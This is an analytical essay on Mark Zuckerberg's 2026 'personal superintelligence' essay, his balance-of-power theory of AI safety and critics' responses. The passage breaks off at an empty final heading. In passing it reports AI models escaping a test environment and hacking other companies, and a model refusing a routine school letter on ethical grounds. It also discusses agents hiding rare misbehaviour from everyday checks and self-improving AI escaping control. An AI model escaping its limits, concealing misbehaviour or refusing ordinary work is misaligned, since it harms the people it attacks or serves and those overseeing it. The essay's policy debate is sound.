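# Mark Zuckerberg's "The Future is for Everyone": the case for personal superintelligence and the case against it

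## How the essay came about

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, on the company's website. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trains its own AI models. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, which Zuckerberg expects people to be using within the next few years. He argues that the great danger is a few companies or governments keeping such AI to themselves, and that the safest course is to give it to everyone.

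The essay makes six promises, each opening with the word "everyone". Everyone will have a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and relationships. They will also have tools for making things, the means to start a business without raising money or hiring a large team, and a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". They will benefit from new science and be able to take part in it. All of this will be free or affordable, with an auction for people who want to pay for more computing power. Zuckerberg gives everyday examples of how he uses his own agent, which watches him train and gives feedback, and plans the recipes he and his daughter bake at the weekend. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that, on the same day as the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough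 to run on a personal computer.

### The vocabulary

Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence in the essay, nor did he in a short letter on the same theme a year earlier, as Engadget complained in *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'*. He came closest on an earnings call the week of the letter, when he spoke of "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025). The vagueness matters because an agent that orders baking ingredients doesn't need that level of intelligence, while Zuckerberg's worry that a self-improving AI could overpower everyone else combined makes sense only for a very strong system.

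An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can browse the web, run programs, send messages or buy things. A personal agent does this for one person, across that person's accounts and devices.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, the technology writer Battelle (2026) counts Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs. Zuckerberg also includes Meta, referring to "Meta, other frontier labs, and clouds".

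A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. If a company releases a model with "open weights", anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it, and the company cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. Zuckerberg usually says "open source", which strictly speaking requires releasing more than the weights. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, note that people who download Muse Glimmer can alter it but do not get everything used to make it.

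Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Zuckerberg defines it as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are usually thinking of a more basic problem, whether a developer can get a very capable system to pursue anyone's goals reliably.

Compute means the chips that train and run AI, plus the data centres and electricity they need. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so doubling a lab's software efficiency has the same effect as doubling its stock of chips.

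### From the letter to the essay

Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights. It released its first Llama models in 2023, and in a 2024 blog post Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Nolan (2025) in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. By the spring of 2025 the effort was in trouble. Critics alleged that test answers had leaked into Llama 4's training data, which a Meta executive denied, and Meta delayed the largest version by months. In response, Zuckerberg spent heavily. In June 2025, according to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta named its new AI unit Meta Superintelligence Labs.

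Zuckerberg then published the 616-word letter *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, hours before Meta's quarterly results. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". It could become a tool for personal empowerment, he wrote, or it could replace "large swaths of society". Others in the industry, he wrote, wanted to automate all valuable work and let humanity "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give each person their own superintelligence, which they would mostly use through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

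Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This fit awkwardly with the rest of the letter, and Nolan took it as a hint that Meta might scale back its open releases, which it later did. It was less of a reversal than it looked, since Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough jump in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

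On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, but not its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as a pivot away from the company's open-source strategy. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was in one respect more closed than its rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could use it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The model came fourth on a composite index of ten benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It trailed in coding and in agentic work, which mattered because Meta planned to sell agents. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July with a public API, and Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg pitched its "very low cost".

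For the four months before the essay, anyone could use Muse Spark for free in Meta's app. People outside Meta could have their own copies of the Llama models, but not of Muse Spark. Offering free use and letting people have copies can both be presented as giving AI to everyone, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them.

Zuckerberg first put the new case to the public on 28 July 2026 in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, where he asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or whether everyone would have it (Zuckerberg, 2026). The summary in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) shows that the op-ed already contained most of the essay's main ideas: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the purpose of superintelligence, and a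 balance of power as the basis of safety. Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that he had written the long essay before the op-ed. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, reports that the work took a month or two.

The day after the op-ed, Meta reported its second-quarter results. On the call with investors, an analyst asked whether consumers would ever catch up with the programmers who were already building things with agents. Zuckerberg replied that it was "extremely unlikely" that, in five years, billions of people would not each have a personal agent working towards their goals day and night. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he offered five years only as an example and added "whatever period of time you want". *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the forecast as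 five years, without those qualifications.

His reasoning on the call was about products. He said agents had taken off in coding first because programmers will put up with fiddly tools and because coding is a closed digital loop that is easier to train on. An agent for billions of people has to "just work". Meta had no such agent on the market then and released its own, Muse, in September.

The numbers that accompanied the forecast were rough. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after operating costs and capital spending, fell 91%, from $8.5 billion a year earlier to $784 million. Weak sales did not cause this, since revenue rose 28%. Meta (2026) gives the components:

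| Second quarter, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 25.6 | 31.9 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | −16.5 | −30.1 |
| Payments on finance leases | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Free cash flow | 8.5 | 0.8 |

The business brought in $6 billion more than the year before, and Meta spent all of that and another $8 billion, mostly on servers, data centres and networks. It expects capital spending of $130–145 billion for all of 2026. The drop in cash flow looks even steeper against the previous two years' average, which Fortune (2026) puts at roughly $12 billion a quarter. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* that the shares fell 4.2% in after-hours trading, while Stanciuc, writing the next morning, put the fall at 10%. A year earlier, the shares had risen by as much as 11% when the letter came out.

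Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and that he wanted people to know his values before those models arrived. He also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch. Ortutay quotes an analyst, Minda Smiley, who saw the op-ed as one piece of a wider advertising and media campaign to tidy up Meta's message on AI. The timing doesn't rule out that Zuckerberg also wanted to calm investors, since he would have known how the quarter was going while he was writing. He could have had all of these motives and still believed what he wrote. As Stanciuc observed, the forecast is also a business plan, in which consumer agents would have to earn enough to justify the spending.

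### Whom Zuckerberg was answering

The heads of AI companies had been publishing manifestos for some time, and Zuckerberg told Heath that people "needed to hear the alternative view". He names no rival lab in the essay, but he writes that he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Heath thought first of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, while Griffin and Wagner thought of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

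Amodei had published two long essays that year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he warned that superhuman AI could do damage on the scale of a civilization unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wanted governments to be able to block a model that fails. He also wrote that AI might cause large and lasting job losses despite efforts to prevent them.

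Zuckerberg's essay directly conflicts with the June proposal because he holds that delaying American releases "even by a month" could itself be a serious risk. His broader charge, that the people predicting doom want "an extreme concentration of power", is less fair to the proposal. Amodei modelled it on the agency that certifies aircraft. He wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and protect it against political favouritism, and he devoted a section of the same essay to the risk of governments using AI to seize power. The charge applies better to the labs' habit of controlling who may use their technology, which Griffin and Wagner also read as Zuckerberg's target.

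The word "doom" fits Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, less well. In a June 2025 essay he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that "whole classes of jobs" would go, but, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*, he expected everyone to end up better off. Zuckerberg's older jibe about living on a dole better fits OpenAI's later policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund and a robot tax. But according to Machine Heart's *Sam Altman Warns Superintelligence Is Near*, the paper also called for universal access to AI, so on that point Altman and Zuckerberg were asking for much the same thing.

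In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. By the time Zuckerberg's essay appeared, critics could point to at least three cases of AI models hacking other companies, including one involving a Meta model. Zuckerberg mentions Hugging Face once, as an example of a company that used open models to repair its defences, but he doesn't mention that AI models had carried out the break-in.

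### The letter and the essay compared

The essay repeats much of the 2025 letter, including the idea of putting power in people's hands, the suspicion of anyone who would direct AI centrally, the glasses, and the observation that 90% of people used to be farmers. It drops the letter's caution about open source. Zuckerberg now writes that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". On the July call, he had given an engineering reason for the pause, saying that open models take extra work to make well-rounded and that he had not wanted to burden the new lab. He did not mention the previous year's safety concerns on the call. The essay also adds requests to government. Zuckerberg wants Washington to keep its controls on chip exports, avoid delaying releases, and leave labs free to practise distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The largest addition is a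 theory of safety based on a "balance of power", a phrase that does not appear in the letter and that the trade site PPC Land counted 23 times in the essay.

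## Zuckerberg's argument: safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg accepts that superintelligence could go badly wrong. His essay on Meta's website discusses lost jobs, cyberattacks, engineered diseases, state surveillance and AI that escapes human control. Unlike most people who worry about these dangers, he thinks each one comes down to somebody having too much power over somebody else, which better technology cannot solve. He proposes a balance of power, in which many actors with comparable AI restrain one another. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

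Zuckerberg also argues that wide distribution makes people richer. He bases this on the history of invention, alluding to the Wright brothers and Michael Faraday as outsiders who achieved what established institutions had not. This economic argument is separate from his safety argument, and either could be right while the other is wrong.

### The premises

Zuckerberg spreads the safety argument over several parts of the essay and leaves some steps unstated. Put in order, and in its strongest form, it runs like this:

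1. People's values and interests conflict, and there is no objective standard of the best life that could settle the conflicts.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. Whoever alone holds superintelligence, whether a person, a company, a government or the AI itself, will shape events to suit itself, and everyone else will be worse off.
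4. Actors with competing interests check one another, as long as none is far stronger than the rest.
5. An agent that serves its user's goals adds to that user's power.
6. Superintelligence is coming, so what remains open is who will have it.

Therefore the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, with the balance tilted towards individuals and away from institutions.

The sixth premise is clearest in the July op-ed, where Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". This premise matters because it rules out everyone waiting to build superintelligence until people know how to control it. The condition in the fourth premise is a charitable addition. Zuckerberg writes that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", but his examples only work if the parties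 are roughly matched.

Zuckerberg's argument doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm. He says in the op-ed that concentration of power would limit people's ability to choose their own future "even with the best intentions". The argument would also hold if alignment research, as most researchers understand it, succeeded completely. If engineers could make an AI do exactly what its operator wants, everyone else would still depend on that operator's goodwill. So a reader who is optimistic about the technical problem has, if anything, more reason to take Zuckerberg's worry seriously.

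Zuckerberg defends the tilt towards individuals by arguing that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so if those labs lead, institutions will gain at individuals' expense. He describes Meta as the company "primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone", which turns a general principle into a case for Meta's success. That case also assumes that people who get superintelligence from Meta will gain power relative to large institutions in general, including Meta itself.

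### The lawyer, the security expert and the business

Three thought experiments carry the step from one holder to many. Only the first appeared in the op-ed.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when "wrong on the merits", and society would be worse off. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would deliver justice more fairly and efficiently than they do today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

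Next he imagines that only one person has a "cybersecurity superintelligence". That person could probably break into almost any technical system. If everyone had one, all systems would become more secure than they are now, because the AI would help harden and update them.

Zuckerberg's last example is a single business with superintelligence, which he argues would outcompete all the others, leaving the market less dynamic and prosperity less widely shared. If everyone had it, people could create things that aren't possible today, and the economy would be more dynamic and spread its gains more widely.

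In all three cases, Zuckerberg argues that an advantage that does harm when one party holds it becomes harmless, or even useful, when everybody holds it. Many ordinary advantages, such as literacy, fit this pattern, but the reason differs in each of his cases. In court, the two lawyers argue against each other over the same question, so equal skill cancels out and the merits decide. In business, the gain comes from more people making more things, so nothing has to cancel out. In computer security, the harm cancels out only if a defender with the AI can close holes faster than an attacker with the same AI can exploit them. That is an empirical claim, which the general pattern can't establish.

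The pattern in the lawyer example does not hold for the ability to design a lethal virus. Giving that ability to billions of people is more dangerous than giving it to one, because one person's virus does not protect anyone from another's. Zuckerberg points out that the same AI might help scientists design vaccines, but a vaccine also needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

Zuckerberg seems to recognize the exception. In the op-ed he singled out biological risks as a case where "more coordination between governments and other institutions" would help. In the essay he asks for limits on the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, faster approval of new treatments, and continued work by labs to reduce the risk in their models. These measures are reasonable, but most of them have little to do with everyone having the same tool. Relying on a balance of power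 is safe where the tool that enables a harm is also enough to stop it.

All three experiments also compare only two extremes, in which either one party or everyone has superintelligence. They leave out a world where a few dozen companies have it under public supervision, which is closer to what most of Zuckerberg's opponents propose. The courtroom example gives everyone a lawyer without considering who supplies it. In practice, most people would get their superintelligence from Meta or one of a few rivals, so both sides of a dispute could depend on the same company. Lawyers' professional rules generally stop one firm from representing both sides of a lawsuit.

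### Alignment as serving the user

The fifth premise requires agents that do what their users want, which Zuckerberg's definition of alignment is meant to ensure. He writes that most labs treat alignment as "a defensive measure for enforcing a centralized set of values". His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical, but he doesn't name the model or give a source for the story. Meta intends its agents to share the user's goals and values instead, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

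Under the new definition, an agent that skilfully helps its user cheat a neighbour is aligned. Either the legal boundaries or the neighbour's own agent must stop the fraud. That fits the rest of the theory, since Zuckerberg wants restraint to come mainly from outside each agent. But someone at the company has to write the boundaries, which are again a centralized set of values, though a shorter one. In the part of the essay on American leadership, he also writes that the leading AI systems should "encode our values".

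Meta's own testing also covers more than the definition does. Its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear), scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) and whether the model can tell when someone is testing it. An engineer needs to know these things before asking whose goals the model serves.

Zuckerberg then claims that mass adoption would show that alignment has been solved. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive details and tasks if it acts against their interests, and that they will not adopt an agent they don't trust. So if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, the agents must be aligned with those people's interests. He later says this holds "by definition".

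If no misaligned agent could win billions of users, then an agent with billions of users is not misaligned. That inference is valid, but its premise is doubtful because people can reject only the faults they notice. Someone whose agent always books a decent hotel, but never the best one for the price, may be content with it. An agent that behaved badly only when it had a rare chance to gain something would pass billions of everyday checks. Wide adoption is some evidence that an agent is useful, and it would expose crude failures quickly, but it is weak evidence that there are no hidden ones.

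The evidence from mass adoption would also come late, because billions of people would already have agents by the time it showed whether giving them to that many people was safe.

And the market test applies only to products, since an AI that a lab keeps for its own research has no customers who could leave. Yet Zuckerberg calls labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario". He also writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement, where AI improves its successors in ever faster rounds, is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". If so, such an AI cannot be aligned in his sense.

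In September 2026, Zuckerberg restated the point more modestly on social media, in response to Amodei's recent proposal that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as writing that people won't want misaligned agents, "so labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". That incentive is far from proof that labs have solved alignment. Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait.

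In the same post, Zuckerberg said AI companies also face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI* (2026). Customers' choices protect customers but do little for the cheated neighbour, who never chose the agent and can't punish its maker by switching to another. A right to sue might help the neighbour, but by including liability, Zuckerberg no longer relies on competition alone.

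### One principle for every risk

Zuckerberg goes through his list of risks and looks in each case for the imbalance behind it.

| Risk | The imbalance | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Automation advances faster than people's own abilities | Agents that teach skills and help people start businesses; compute spent on invention |
| Data centres | Communities host them without a large enough share of the benefits | Local jobs, school funding and company-built power supplies |
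| Cyberattacks | Attackers outmatch defenders | Security tools for everyone; more compute for defenders; early model access for government |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Attackers outmatch defenders | Control of physical materials; faster approval of treatments; work by labs to reduce the risk |
| State tyranny | Government outweighs citizens | Personal agents with few restrictions and a fully private mode |
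| Loss of American leadership | Rival states pull ahead | Faster building, chip export controls, no release delays, wide distribution of American models |
| Loss of control over AI | One central AI outweighs humanity | Many agents serving different people; several labs whose models have different values |
| Self-improving AI | One system gains more effective compute than everyone else combined | Most intelligence stays directed by people towards their own goals |

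Zuckerberg uses "balance" to describe several different arrangements. For two litigants, it means equality. For the police and criminals, it means that the police have the advantage, since he writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". For the United States and its rivals, it means an American lead, and for people and self-improving AI, it means that people together hold most of the power.

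It is sensible to want different distributions of power in different cases, but the principle of balancing power doesn't determine which distribution to want. Zuckerberg has to decide first that the police should be stronger than criminals, democracies stronger than autocracies, and citizens strong against the state. Most of his readers will agree, but they will do so because of their ideas about who has legitimate authority, which a theory of competing interests doesn't supply.

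The requirements in the rows on misuse and tyranny are hard to satisfy together. A government must be strong enough to defeat any criminal who has superintelligence, yet not so strong that it can oppress citizens who have the same. Zuckerberg acknowledges "a constant tension in democracy" on this point. He would give the government training checkpoints, which are saved copies of models taken before training ends, and "potentially some period of advantage in using advanced systems". By his third premise, citizens should fear a government with better AI than anyone else. He answers that early access for the state should not delay or restrict access for individuals, and that people should be able to use their agents in complete privacy. Privacy limits what the state can see but doesn't remove its advantage.

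The row on data centres has little to do with the theory. Money for teachers and a promise about electricity prices are terms of a deal with the people who live near the data centres, and they would make sense whatever one believed about superintelligence.

### From one AI to many

Even if no single AI can please everyone, it doesn't follow that many AIs are safe, because that depends on what happens when they interact. If people's interests really are opposed, giving each person a much more powerful tool could just as well make their conflicts worse. The case for safety therefore depends entirely on the fourth premise, that competing actors check one another, which the diversity of human values does not support.

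Zuckerberg also sets a very high standard, benevolence to everyone, which no judge or government meets. A single AI that disappointed many people might still avoid killing any of them. An opponent can therefore accept that values conflict and still hope for an AI that respects a short list of things nearly everyone wants, such as staying alive. Zuckerberg's third premise gives him a better reply than his second, because whoever controlled such an AI could rewrite the list.

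Platformer, a technology newsletter, faults the essay for redefining safety as a question of how power is distributed rather than of control over the systems themselves. It objects that if developers cannot reliably control a very capable AI, distributing it doesn't distribute power to people, because users would not control their agents' power.

Zuckerberg has two possible answers and doesn't quite commit to either. The first is that AIs with different goals would check one another even if nobody controlled them. He leans this way when he hopes for several labs whose models "have different values", which makes little sense if every agent simply takes on its user's values. He also writes that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" while the balance of power favours people. But a few paragraphs earlier he doubts that anyone can rely on superintelligence "not directed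 by people", even when several such systems balance each other. The second answer is that users will control their agents, which he supports with the adoption argument. So the balance of power depends on solving at least part of the technical problem that he calls the conventional view's mistake.

### Equal access or wide access

The essay promises wide access through free and paid versions, but its courtroom example needs something closer to equality. If one litigant's AI can use a thousand times as much computing power on the case as the other's, that litigant has an unfair advantage even though both have a superintelligent lawyer.

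The argument about misuse, by contrast, depends on some actors having more compute than others. Zuckerberg had already made it in 2024 to defend open models. In the passage Time quotes, he reasoned that if everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". The objection also applies to the essay, since more compute helps a dictator track down journalists just as it helps police track down a bomber. Zuckerberg partly concedes the point in his section on tyranny.

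Giving individuals a larger share of the total doesn't settle this. Suppose three billion ordinary people directed 60% of the world's AI computing in equal shares, and one company directed the other 40%. People would have a clear majority, but the company would have two billion times as much computing as any one of them. They could restrain the company only by acting together, and according to the first premise, they want different things. People do act together against powerful companies, but mostly through unions, courts, regulators and elections.

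Zuckerberg could fairly reply that a check does not require equal strength, only enough to make an attack fail or not worthwhile. A person with a competent lawyer often beats a richer opponent with a brilliant one. In computer security, he writes, wide deployment will definitively leave systems safer once superintelligence has made most of the world's code "verifiably secure". If software had no exploitable flaws, extra compute for finding them would be useless, and modest access would be enough for everybody. Markets and political campaigns have no such ceiling, because success there depends on being better than the other side, and a small free allowance of intelligence may not be much help against a large paid one.

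### The analogy with democracy

The fourth premise gets much of its appeal from an analogy with democracy. Zuckerberg wants to handle each risk through the right balance of power, "as western society has in democratic governing institutions". He is right that democracies don't wait for a perfectly benevolent ruler, and that they set ambitious people against one another. But rivalry is only part of how democracies work. A court can strike down a law because a constitution gives it that authority and other officials obey the ruling. A legislature can refuse a president money. Each citizen has one vote and can't buy more.

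The thought experiments also depend on law. Two superintelligent lawyers produce justice only if there is a judge whom neither can bribe or frighten, and someone to enforce the verdict. The competing businesses need contracts, property rights and a rule against sabotaging rivals. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, titles his discussion of the theory "Zuckerberg's war of all against all", borrowing the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's description of life without a government. That reading of the essay is too harsh, because Zuckerberg wants well-equipped police, courts and armed forces. But the phrase fairly describes what the word "naturally" would commit him to if he relied on it alone.

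A more defensible version of the fourth premise is that competing actors check one another under rules that someone can enforce on all of them. Zuckerberg's legal boundaries for agents and his September appeal to liability both fit this version. But it helps him less against his opponents, because democratic law includes checks that apply before anyone gets hurt, such as the approval of new medicines and the certification of aircraft, which was Amodei's model for testing AI. Zuckerberg's fear of delaying American releases may be justified, but it concerns competition with China and does not depend on any belief about checks and balances.

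The analogy is weakest between countries. No court or police force has authority over the United States and China the way national courts have authority over companies and citizens. If competing powers naturally check each other, one would expect Zuckerberg to rely on that between countries, but he asks for export controls and an American lead instead.

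## What critics and supporters said

Hardly any critics of Zuckerberg's essay wanted one company or government to hold superintelligence alone. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and disliked most of the essay, calls concentrated AI power terrifying. The critics disagree with Zuckerberg about the remedy, and at least as much with one another. About two weeks after publication, The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* described the reception as sharply divided and tilted towards suspicion.

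### Control before distribution

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied within a day. Chan and Ortutay quote him asking what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" than the models that had recently hacked other companies. He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and developers to build "controllable AI tools" instead, which he thinks could still bring scientific breakthroughs.

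Aguirre rejects Zuckerberg's assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. If governments can stop everybody from building it, nobody can monopolize it, and there is no need to choose between superintelligence for the few and for the many. But if one state or lab kept working on it in secret, it could end up as the only holder of superintelligence, the outcome Zuckerberg fears most. Aguirre's case therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could find a large training run that somebody wanted to hide.

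In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In the series, one family enforces a brutal peace while it has all the dragons, civil war follows when two factions have them, and nobody proposes giving every person a dragon to make the realm safe.

Newton's comparison of AI to dragons is lopsided, because an AI that finds security holes can also help close them, while a dragon can only burn things. Taken literally, the story also implies that one family should keep all the dragons, which Newton doesn't want. His argument is better without the story. Developers struggle to constrain their agents even in tests, so he thinks it reckless to speed up the agents' improvement while giving more people access to them. He adds that Zuckerberg never explains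 how to handle harms that society can't learn to manage by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

Newton is right about the text. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg writes that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", then "we should adjust our strategy". He reasons that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. But another possible reason is that few of the people who want to make them have the skill, and a free AI tutor with PhD-level knowledge of every subject would remove that barrier.

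Some of Meta's own senior staff share part of this worry. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Newton notes that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Other signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. People kept signing, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

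The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were most worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

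They want governments involved because a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. An agreement solves the problem only if each party can check that the others are keeping it. Some experts told Nolan they had in mind something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on all sides.

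The statement conflicts with Zuckerberg's view of competition, but not with his whole theory. A Meta executive could sign it and still want everyone to have a personal agent. In September, after Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea, Zuckerberg replied on social media that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, ABC News reports. He also thinks every lab can do so on its own.

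That reply is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he writes that any lab that doesn't give substantial compute to self-improving AI "will inherently fall behind". If so, a lab that stops such work for safety also falls behind. Delaying a consumer product, as Meta did with Muse, loses a company some customers. But by his account, losing the race to self-improvement could leave one system with more power than everyone else combined, so a lab that believes this has a strong reason not to stop first.

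Zuckerberg also writes that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour, so he accepts coordination in principle. The signatories want the means of coordinating to exist before anyone needs them, and international verification would probably take years to set up.

Some officials went further than the signatories. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the labs to agree immediately on a common pace. They wrote that coordinating their pace was probably the only way the labs could prevent a catastrophe.

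Other labs could ignore Meta's opinions about safeguards when it was well behind, but its models had improved by November, so its position mattered more to this dispute. Yank-Jacobs notes that Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, ranked among the most capable models. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading lab adopts high safety standards and rivals have to match them. A strong competitor that puts speed first can reverse that pressure.

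### Open AI without Meta in the middle

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with him, Shapira calls his position "decentralized acceleration". Goertzel is therefore no ally of Aguirre's, but he also rejected nearly all of Zuckerberg's plan, while agreeing with its goal, in a reply published the same day as the essay. Jim Shimabukuro quotes from the reply in a survey of the first day's reactions, which he wrote with the help of an AI model.

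Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among the users of a system from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, two users may be evenly matched while both depend on Meta. He compares this to "home ownership in a company town", where a resident may own a house outright but one employer owns nearly all the workplaces and shops.

His distinction is clearest when the company changes its terms. If Meta raised the price of its agent, or barred it from helping with some lawful task, a customer could cancel but would lose the agent and perhaps everything it had learned about them. Someone running a downloaded model at home could keep using it as before.

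Goertzel also pointed out that "everyone" has exceptions, since Zuckerberg supports export controls and early access for American security agencies. He complained that the essay barely covers how developers would build good values into a superintelligence. Zuckerberg would answer that the values should come from the user, but that leaves the engineering problem unsolved.

Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, makes a similar argument for more practical reasons. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important. Attackers can use AI to break into voting systems and the systems that pay out benefits, he said, and shared access to open models helps protect those systems. But he argued that if everyone used AI that Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. He wants support for open AI from outside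 the big companies, and "as much competition as possible".

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, has spent years arguing for a decentralized internet, often citing Meta as an example of what went wrong. In his Techdirt article *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he agrees with basically everything Zuckerberg says about open models, including his defence of distillation, but doesn't believe Zuckerberg will act on it. He credits Meta for React and PyTorch, two widely used open-source programming tools, but thinks the company supports openness almost entirely for the sake of its market position.

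Masnick also recalls that Facebook sued people who tried to build on top of it. He links to a 2016 case in which an appeals court held that a service broke federal computer-crime law by accessing Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook had told it to stop. A personal agent does roughly the same thing when it logs in to a person's accounts and acts for them, whether or not the companies that run those accounts approve. So one good test of Zuckerberg's commitment is whether Meta lets rival agents work for their users inside Instagram and WhatsApp as freely as Muse does.

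Zuckerberg gave this group a practical answer in a September interview with Alex Heath. According to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he doubted that billions of people would "buy a Mac Studio and configure it" at home. He is surely right, and most people don't run their own email servers either. But they can choose an email provider and switch to another. Similarly, many companies could host the same open model, and users could move an agent's memory between them. Lane's demand for competition suggests this arrangement, which Zuckerberg's remark about home computers doesn't address.

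### Who "everyone" is

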